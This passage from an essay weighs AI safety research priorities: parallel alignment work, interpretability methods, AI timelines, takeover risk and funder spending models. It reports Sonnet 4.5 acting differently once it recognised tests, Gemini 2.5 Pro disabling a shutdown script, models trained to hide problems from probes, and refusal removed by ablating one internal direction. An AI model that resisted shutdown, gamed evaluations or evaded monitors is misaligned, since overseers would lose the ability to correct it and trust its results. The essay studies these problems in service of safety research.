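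A further difficulty for AI safety is that its schools disagree most about systems that do not exist yet. Anyone could build a Leyden jar and get a shock from it, but no present experiment can show how a superintelligent system would behave. This problem becomes less severe as AI advances. People had theorised for years that models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. Once Sonnet 4.5 behaved this way, researchers with quite different theories had the same behaviour to explain.

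### Whether researchers' efforts add up

Some people think the lack of a paradigm also prevents a larger field from working faster. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with the vision to lead sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, and did not think Wentworth's work helped either of them much. He thought assistants and operational support might double a leader's speed, but said several attempts to get more than one such leader working in the same direction had failed.

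Soares does not think anyone is making a mistake, because the space of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition strong enough to follow, and those intuitions point in different directions. But if every approach would take 30 years to succeed, adding more approaches would not produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one started. Soares thinks that alignment has a lot of *serial depth*, meaning that people must take many research steps one after another. On this view, time is scarcer than researchers, and funders cannot make up for lost years by spending more later.

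This argument depends mostly on each approach taking a fixed 30 years, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose instead that the time each approach needs is random, with an average of 30 years, and that success is equally likely in every year until it comes. With *n* independent approaches, the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. With ten approaches, the average wait would be three years, the same as if the work of ten researchers had added up perfectly.

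Soares's conclusion holds again if every approach has a minimum length. If each one takes 20 years plus a random further time that averages 10, the expected wait with ten approaches is 20 + 10/10, or 21 years, compared with 30 for a single approach. It would therefore be useful to know how much of a theory programme's schedule no amount of parallel work could remove, but nobody has measured this for alignment. One academic commenter guessed that intellectually demanding new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature, and could think of no case where anyone had sped this up.

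Extra directions are also valuable when most of them fail. If each of ten directions has an independent 5% chance of working at all, there is a 40% chance that at least one works. In the running example, a second theory programme with the same odds as Project B would raise the chance that at least one is ready by 2035 from 50% to 75% if the two succeed or fail independently. If both depend on the same missing idea, the second would not raise that chance.

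Other commenters disputed Soares's evidence. Interpretability and *scalable oversight*, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, both had several groups working on them and had grown quickly. A researcher who spends years failing to interest anybody else may have an unproductive idea. Some of the fragmentation could also be cultural. Academic reviewers reject work that ignores earlier results, whereas the online forums where much alignment theory appears tend to reward people for inventing their own version. If that is the main cause, editors and funders could help reduce the fragmentation.

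Interpretability findings do accumulate in places. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines a paper on how a network learned to do a mathematical task. That second paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm was stronger than its methods could strictly support, because removing parts of a network shows what they contribute but doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Yet several groups have independently replicated the findings, which also led to specific predictions that could have failed. The commenter who offered interpretability as a counterexample knew, however, that Soares rated it lower, and someone who shares Soares's views can reply that work divides easily among many people only when it avoids the central problem. This reply has some force in alignment theory, where nobody has successfully divided the central problem, but it doesn't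 explain why the problem would be indivisible.

### Interpretability changes direction

Interpretability may have had a paradigm for some time, if shared results and replication are signs of one. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argued this in June 2025 in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. "Mech interp" is short for *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Sharkey distinguishes two waves of research within one paradigm and thinks the second has reached a crisis, Kuhn's term for a widespread loss of confidence in the existing approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crisis can begin when scientists come to doubt an instrument that much of their work depends on.

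*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* had taken the opposite view in 2024, using a thought experiment about microprocessors. Engineers understand these chips at every level, yet a scientist who disabled their parts one by one and watched what went wrong would not discover how they are organised. Interpretability researchers study neural networks in a similar way, and may lack the concepts to make sense of what they see.

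The tool in doubt is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope each item will match a concept people can recognise. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In early December 2025, it announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

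Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already lowered his expectations by July 2025. That month he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help if other techniques filled the gaps.

The main reason was disappointment. Six months after the Anthropic paper that made the method popular, the team felt it had learned little about whether the method would ever deliver what it had hoped for. It had measured its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of dictionary items. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and although the scores improved, nobody knew what a smaller error meant for what the tool could do.

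Google DeepMind's team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few items from an autoencoder's dictionary would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did similarly poorly when researchers tried to use them to remove knowledge from a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they did no better than the steering vector, which had needed only one pair of prompts. But they were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that the technique is useful for some purposes but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

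It also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering that look hard to remove. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, which hides what the disabled one was doing. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error is not just noise. The behaviour that matters most now comes from large models that reason at length and use other software, and most existing techniques work badly on these models.

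The team's new method starts from a real goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested. Researchers then choose a *proxy task*, which they can measure on today's models and which should show progress towards the goal. They try simple methods before inventing complicated ones. They also limit the time spent on purely exploratory work, ideally to two weeks, after which it should produce a testable prediction. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values results within two to five years, because it thinks powerful AI could arrive that soon and that short timelines are the most important to influence.

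A study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used simple methods, without looking inside the network, to investigate behaviour that appeared to be self-preservation. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and complying. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

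Others had reached similar conclusions about how to measure progress. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks good criteria for evaluating its work and has less need of new methods. They propose judging a finding by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship".

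### The case for full understanding

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* came out on 5 December 2025, within days of the announcement. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer several false assumptions at once. A mechanistic explanation could likewise expose false assumptions when two theories of a model predict the same behaviour, such as when one is that the model is scheming. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works will have a better idea of when it will stop working.

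Gao accepts that a field needs feedback but thinks full reverse-engineering already gets enough. Researchers can write down what they think a component represents, replace its activity with what the explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs. They can also test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The best current methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, but Gao takes this to mean only that there is a lot of room to improve. The next milestone would be a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

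One critic replied that nobody could understand an entire advanced model, because it reflects more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering a single question about it with certainty would be just as hard, since that would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. If the ambitious programme aims only to give better answers than behavioural tests can, the critic saw no reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic one. The critic still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

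Another commenter made a better argument for the ambitious programme. A probe or a steering vector gives developers a signal, and they will be tempted to train models until the signal looks good. This rewards models that hide the problem from the probe. Developers can slow this but may not be able to prevent it, so every pragmatic method could have a limit to its usefulness. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct the cause instead. No experiment has yet shown that a detailed explanation is harder to fool than a simple probe, though researchers could test this on small models now.

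*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the incentives facing researchers who study a model's internals. It argues that they do extra work, then have to compete on task scores with people who treat the model as a black box. Projects therefore survive if they beat the black-box methods, whether or not anybody learned anything from them.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, who works on theories of intelligence and agency, objected to the whole style of reasoning. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that paid off within ten years. Ngo wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind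 answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks that methods such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people must know in advance that safety work will be enough. That would be a very demanding standard for a near-term tool, and Project A, the imaginary monitor, would not meet it.

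Google DeepMind's team agrees with Ngo that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team believes that curiosity-driven work already takes up too much of the field, because researchers enjoy it. Wentworth's selection argument implies instead that the field has too much tractable work. Both explanations are plausible, but neither includes data on how many researchers do each kind of work.

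The team has strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general-purpose tool, but much weaker evidence against reverse-engineering as a whole. Gao's circuits came from a different method, but they have not yet passed the kind of test the autoencoders failed, which requires a technique to beat simple alternatives at something useful. The team says it would welcome any complex method that passed. A funder can reasonably support both programmes while asking the ambitious one to attempt such a test soon, perhaps by finding a hidden goal planted in a small model.

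### What tools and theory give each other

The research behind the audit of Sonnet 4.5 began out of curiosity, became a tool and left basic researchers with a new phenomenon to explain. Google DeepMind's team thinks that Lindsey's group succeeded partly because it was among the first to study the internals of new models and could read private records of their training. As the previous section described, outside researchers rarely get such access. A laboratory has more reason to grant it to people who can help with a release, so useful tools can help basic researchers get data. Such tools also give the science some credibility with people who cannot judge its theories but can see that interpretability researchers repaired a developer's broken tests, at least in part.

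Theory in turn determines what a test result means. Kuhn's example is Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law almost a century after Newton published it. Without Newton's theory, Kuhn writes, measurements made with the machine "would have meant nothing at all". Anthropic's 0% was a similar case, because it looked like a measure of alignment until someone realised that the model recognised the tests. Interpreting the corrected 8% takes even more theory, because its meaning depends on what else the steering vector contains.

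Misuse safeguards provide another example. Researchers including members of Google DeepMind's team proposed that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its internal activity. If so, anyone able to edit the model could stop it from refusing by removing that direction, and removing it did have that effect. A test that only sent the model harmful requests would have missed this weakness, because the unedited model would have refused them. The theory showed that training a model to refuse offers little protection once people can download and alter it.

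Researchers can also build tests of how well they understand a model. In one, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. The exercise was easier than a real investigation would be, because the searchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. But unlike real cases of suspected scheming, it had a known right answer, and it let people compare a sophisticated technique with a simple search on equal terms.

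The running example values each project separately, so a funder who relied on it would miss the gains from these exchanges. Suppose that transcripts flagged by Project A, the monitor, raise Project B's chance of being ready by 2035 from 50% to 55%. Under the broad view, this adds 40% × 5% × 0.8 × 3, or about 0.05 units of risk reduction. Suppose also that early results from Project B help engineers maintain the monitor, so that the share of it that applies in 2035 rises from 0.4 to 0.5. That adds another 0.04 units. The total gain of 0.09 units is more than half of what the monitor alone contributes in 2035.

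## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes a project's value

A project has to be finished before transformative AI arrives, but the arrival date also affects how well people can tell which work will matter, how many others will work on the same problem, and how good the future is likely to be if the work succeeds. The philosopher Toby Ord described some of these effects in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project about existential risk, which covers human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover.

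One effect, which Ord calls *nearsightedness*, favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

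Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them. *Course setting* means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, and a correction saves more when it comes sooner. *Self-improvement* gives a person or organisation a lasting benefit, such as a degree or better management, and starting early gives them longer to use it. *Growth* increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work, since recruits recruit others until most of the naturally interested people have joined. Work with a lot of serial depth, meaning many steps that must be done in order, also has to start early. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, so they did not show that anyone needed to start decades ahead.

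Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and concentrate on specific risks in the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, give the field academic standing or help it attract money and people. His advice assumed that 25 to 35 years would pass before most of the risk from AI occurred. He based this estimate on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050.

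The decade Ord set aside for building ended in about 2024, so by his schedule, research on specific risks would now be the better choice even if expert forecasts had stayed at 2040. Nearsightedness remains a serious problem for anyone preparing for AI that arrives in 2045, but it is less of a problem for someone preparing for AI that could arrive within a few years, because they already know which companies are likely to build it and roughly how.

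### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do specific research sooner. Many people will have the chance to work on a risk that is 40 years away, but only those working now can do anything about one that is five years away. An early risk therefore gets less work in total, so extra work on it usually does more good.

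Cotton-Barratt's model compares the value of a little extra work on two problems. In the "soon" problem, *S*, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" problem, *L*, it arrives in the 50 years after that. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a few orders of magnitude. The model therefore assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of *r*, the total resources people devote to a problem before they need the answer. Each doubling of resources adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*. If the later problem will eventually receive ten times the resources of the soon problem, an extra unit adds a tenth as much to the chance of success there.

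**Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)**

Here *p* is the chance of facing the problem, and *n* measures how useful today's work will be, allowing for nearsightedness. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios and one for *h*, the work people had already done on each problem.

| Ratio | What it compares | Range of estimates | Median |
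|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of an early arrival against a later one | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of today's work | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total resources each problem will receive | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the problem of AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought a later arrival was four or five times as likely.

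That calculation ignores growth. In a second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when people need the answer. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total, so the arrival date no longer matters. The value of an extra unit then depends on the percentage it adds to today's total, which depends on *h*. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work.

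Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded only that they weakly favoured more work on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early. The estimates vary too much to support a stronger conclusion, since multiplying the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. For anyone who now thinks human-level AI is at least as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years, the first ratio is at least 1. If nothing else had changed, the two models would give at least 15 and 3, so preparing for an early arrival would be the better choice under both. The other ratios have presumably changed too, and many people would now put the boundary between "soon" and "later" well before 2035.

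### Broad timelines

In March 2026, Ord argued that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts still disagree and nobody can justifiably dismiss the others' views. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

Even people known for short timelines spread their forecasts over many years. Ord cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. He gave a 28% chance that it would happen in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later terms. Planning only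 for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord used the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, write and publish it and for readers to respond. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, which would make the book too late, so the book loses 20% of its expected value. To make up for that loss, it would only have to be 1.25 times as good as a project that has its effect immediately. Ord thinks people's best option is quite often several times better than their second best. He guessed that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have its effect, it will still be their best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

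Ord expects AI safety to become less neglected, which gives direct work done now a further advantage over slow projects. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Suppose a year of research does twice as much good now as it will in five years, because few people are doing it yet. Delaying it for five years would then halve its value, while the chance of being too late would reduce its value by only a fifth.

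A later arrival also means that the work has to fit a different world. Nine years before Ord was writing, there were no large language models. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different source of advanced chips and much stronger public feeling about AI. A plan that relies on particular officials or companies is therefore less likely to apply at later dates, so its *s(t)* falls for political reasons even if its technical assumptions still hold.

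Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting on an early arrival. A reader replied that most skilled people should still focus on early dates, partly because work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI arrives early. Another reader thought specialists were not hedging well at all, because many of those who study problems other than alignment assume they have a long time to solve them.

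### The forecasts of November 2026

The calculation for the book depends on the 1 in 5 figure, and several forecasters now think a much earlier arrival is likely. Many of them were reacting to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

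*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters cannot check how METR interpreted it.

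In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months.

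Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Mowshowitz (2026) is slightly more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. These forecasts all draw heavily on METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

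Some forecasts give a much later date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The panel's median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms top experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. But its members answered in April and May, well before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight, though 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast that reaches decades ahead.

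On Lifland and colleagues' figures, a book started now would lose 35% to 65% of its value just from the chance that advanced AI arrives before 2028. Jurkovic argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or a much slower pace of development. If they succeeded, every other project would have more time, but the accounting used here leaves out this benefit because it treats the probabilities of the arrival dates as fixed.

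Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, as they may, and any plan with no fallback if they come later. Few projects could meet both conditions, but a funder can meet them more easily by supporting several projects that produce results at different times.

### Takeover risk and the value of the future

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor argue that the value of averting an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Averting a takeover does less good if a dictator then controls the world. They say this is missing from the common argument that work has more leverage if advanced AI arrives early, which is based on fewer people having had time to work on the problem and a higher risk of takeover.

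They write the expected value of the future as P × V. *P* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *V* is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. They set the value of a future after a takeover at zero and that of the best achievable future at one. A project can help in two ways:

- *Takeover impact* is the increase in *P* multiplied by *V*. A better method for controlling advanced AI would have this kind of impact.
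- *Trajectory impact* is the increase in *V* multiplied by *P*. It could come from preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize power.

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To estimate *V* at each date, they multiply four probabilities, each conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and met the preceding conditions.

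| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They avoid major failures in reflecting on values and bargaining with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
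| Published estimate of *V* | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates imply that the future is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill's imply that it is worth 54% more. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case.

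MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would achieve this larger reduction, and suggest that they focus on short timelines. Funders have more reason to focus on dates around 2035. With only a year or two available, experienced people would probably be scarcer than money, which fits the shortages of mentors and grant assessors that organisations already report. New organisations would also have little time to hire and train staff. A funder with more time could increase spending gradually and might also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

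Resources may also grow in the meantime. *Forethought* considers annual growth of 10% to 25% plausible, based on the history of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and supports much AI safety work. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases this range on estimates of how fast the movement's membership and committed funding grew. Such growth would multiply resources by about 2 to 6 between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would probably spend more too, leaving fewer outstanding opportunities.

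For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour arrival dates more than ten years away. They expect *P* to be higher then, because people will have had longer to learn about the risk and AI will probably improve more slowly once it automates research. They also note, on the other side, that the current paradigm may be unusually safe. They don't know whether *V* will be easier or harder to improve if advanced AI arrives later.

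These recommendations rest on very uncertain numbers. The Forethought pair first expected *V* to be highest on the longest timelines, but changed their minds partly because an authoritarian China might have more influence over a later transition. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short timelines rank highest. They consider the distinction between *P* and *V* more important than their estimates of either.

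Taylor's estimate also contains an arithmetic error. Her probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this reduces the estimated advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor name extreme concentration of power as the main reason *V* is lower on short timelines. Yet Taylor's probability of avoiding it is only 5% higher in relative terms for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 8% higher. Their probabilities for the last two conditions differ more between the two dates, by 10% to 14% for Taylor and 21% to 22% for MacAskill. Their explanation could still be right, because power shared among 100 people would also make good values less likely to prevail. But most of the gap in *V* comes from questions nobody has much evidence about, and Taylor calls her numbers for both conditions "illegible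 guesses".

### Who should prepare for which date

Oscar Delaney, who commented on drafts of the Forethought note, gives further reasons to prepare for an early arrival and for a later one. An early arrival is easier to predict, and people who prepare for one can usually change plans if it doesn't happen. But many people in AI safety are young and will be more influential later, and a future US government may be more receptive to regulation. Delaney therefore thinks people should specialise. Staff at leading AI developers can prepare for very early dates and high-school students for later ones, even if both groups agree on the probabilities.

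Optimists and pessimists may also have reason to prepare for different arrival dates, even if they agree that an early arrival is more dangerous. Suppose that effort moves the chance of success, *P*, along an S-shaped logistic curve, so that a little extra effort has an effect proportional to *P* × (1 − *P*). This is 0.25 when *P* is 50%, and about 0.05 when *P* is 5% or 95%. An optimist might put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 50% for an early arrival and 95% for a late one, in which case preparing for the early arrival would have about five times the effect. For a pessimist who put the chances at 5% and 50%, preparing for the late arrival would have about five times the effect.

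Being able to change plans later can greatly affect what to do now. Suppose a planner has 500 researchers and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 20 years. If it has not arrived after 10 years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. Giving both dates equal effort therefore means assigning all 500 to the earlier date for the first decade. This argument fails for work that requires a long series of consecutive steps. A theory programme that needs 15 years of such steps will be unfinished after 20 years if nobody starts it until year 10.

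*Timelines to what?* turns considerations like these into a set of weights. It starts with when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because these may come some time before or after AI reaches a particular level of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, who had debated bottlenecks with Wentworth, endorsed a rough division of the decisions' importance among four periods. The proposal multiplies each period's share by the leverage people have in that period, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

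| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

For example, a person is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect afterwards. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. Using the shares of decision importance, the person scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) without the degree and 63 (1.4 × 45) with it. Using the leverage weights, they score about 87 without the degree and 61 with it.

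The leverage figures are roughly adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey and, according to the proposal, may be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse choice whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following eight years. If the survey figures ignore the value of the future, MacAskill's estimates would reduce the advantage of early work from threefold to about 1.9, which is still above 1.2. The person's decision therefore doesn't require a precise figure, only that early work has at least a modest advantage.

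### Timing in the running example

To see the effect of timing alone on Projects A and B, ignore the applicable share for now and assume that each project applies in full whenever it is ready. Project A, the monitor, is ready before every possible date and reduces risk by 1 unit, so it scores 1.00 on both views. Project B, the theory programme, reduces risk by 3 units but may not be ready. On the broad view its score is:

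3 × (30% × 5% + 40% × 50% + 30% × 80%) = 1.37

On the short view it is:

3 × (70% × 5% + 20% × 50% + 10% × 80%) = 0.65

The two people disagree only about when AI will arrive, yet they rank the projects in opposite orders. If someone starting from the broad view raises the probability of 2029 and keeps the probabilities of the other two dates in the same proportion, the ranking reverses when the probability of 2029 passes about 51%. The November forecasts would put many people above that threshold. Someone who accepted the 2050 median would put at least half the probability after the last date in the example, when Project B would have had even longer to finish.

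These scores assume that a project does the same good at every date once it is ready. Leverage weights relax this assumption. The next table applies two sets of weights to the broad view. One uses Taylor's estimates of *V*, with her 2027 figure used for 2029, the 2045 figure corrected and 2035 set to 1. The other uses the weights of 3, 1 and 1/3 from *Timelines to what?*. The weights change the units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

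| View and weights | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad view, timing alone | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Short view, timing alone | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Broad view, weighted by the value of the future | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Broad view, weighted 3, 1 and 1/3 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

Under Taylor's estimates, Project B stays ahead by nearly as much as before. Under the larger leverage weights, Project A is ahead, so a person who gives arrival in 2029 only a 30% chance can still reasonably choose the monitor. But they should check what the threefold weight includes, because part of the case for it is that people can tailor work more precisely to an early arrival, and the applicable share already reflects some of that advantage.

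## When a funder should spend

A funder with an endowment has to decide when to spend it as well as what to spend it on. Invested money grows, so a funder who waits can pay for more research. But research that finishes after transformative AI arrives may be useless, and a large budget spent in one year buys less per dollar than the same sum spread over ten.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that weighs these effects against each other. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can.) In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's control over how other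 people develop AI, through personal connections or laws.

The funder's money changes at this rate:

**dM/dt = r(t) × M(t) − x(t) − y(t)**

*M* is the money, *t* is time in years and *r* is the rate at which investments grow. The funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on influence. The stock of research, *R*, changes at this rate:

**dR/dt = x(t)^η × R(t)^α + λ × R(t)**

The exponent *η* sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook chose 0.3, so doubling a year's spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. Doubling the speed of progress takes about ten times the yearly spending, so doing the same research in half the time costs about five times as much in total. The exponent *α* is positive if existing research makes further research cheaper and negative if existing work makes it more expensive. Cook set it to zero, which assumes neither effect. The rate *λ* is how much usefulness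 old research gains or loses each year. Cook set it to −3%, a yearly loss.

Influence, *I*, follows a similar equation but is a worse investment. Its returns diminish faster, and it loses half its value in under three years because the developers a funder influences may fall behind others. It also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

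The two stocks combine into *preparedness*, *S*:

**S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here *γ* is the weight on research, and *ρ* sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. The two simply add when *ρ* is 1, and the scarcest-input rule applies when *ρ* is very negative. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it without influencing AI developers.

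An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into *Q*, the chance that things go well if AGI arrives at that moment:

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))**

*S₀* is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, *l* is the steepness of the curve and *e* is about 2.718. As on the logistic curve for optimists and pessimists, extra preparedness achieves most near the middle. Finally, the funder chooses *x* and *y* for every year to make the overall chance of success, *U*, as large as possible:

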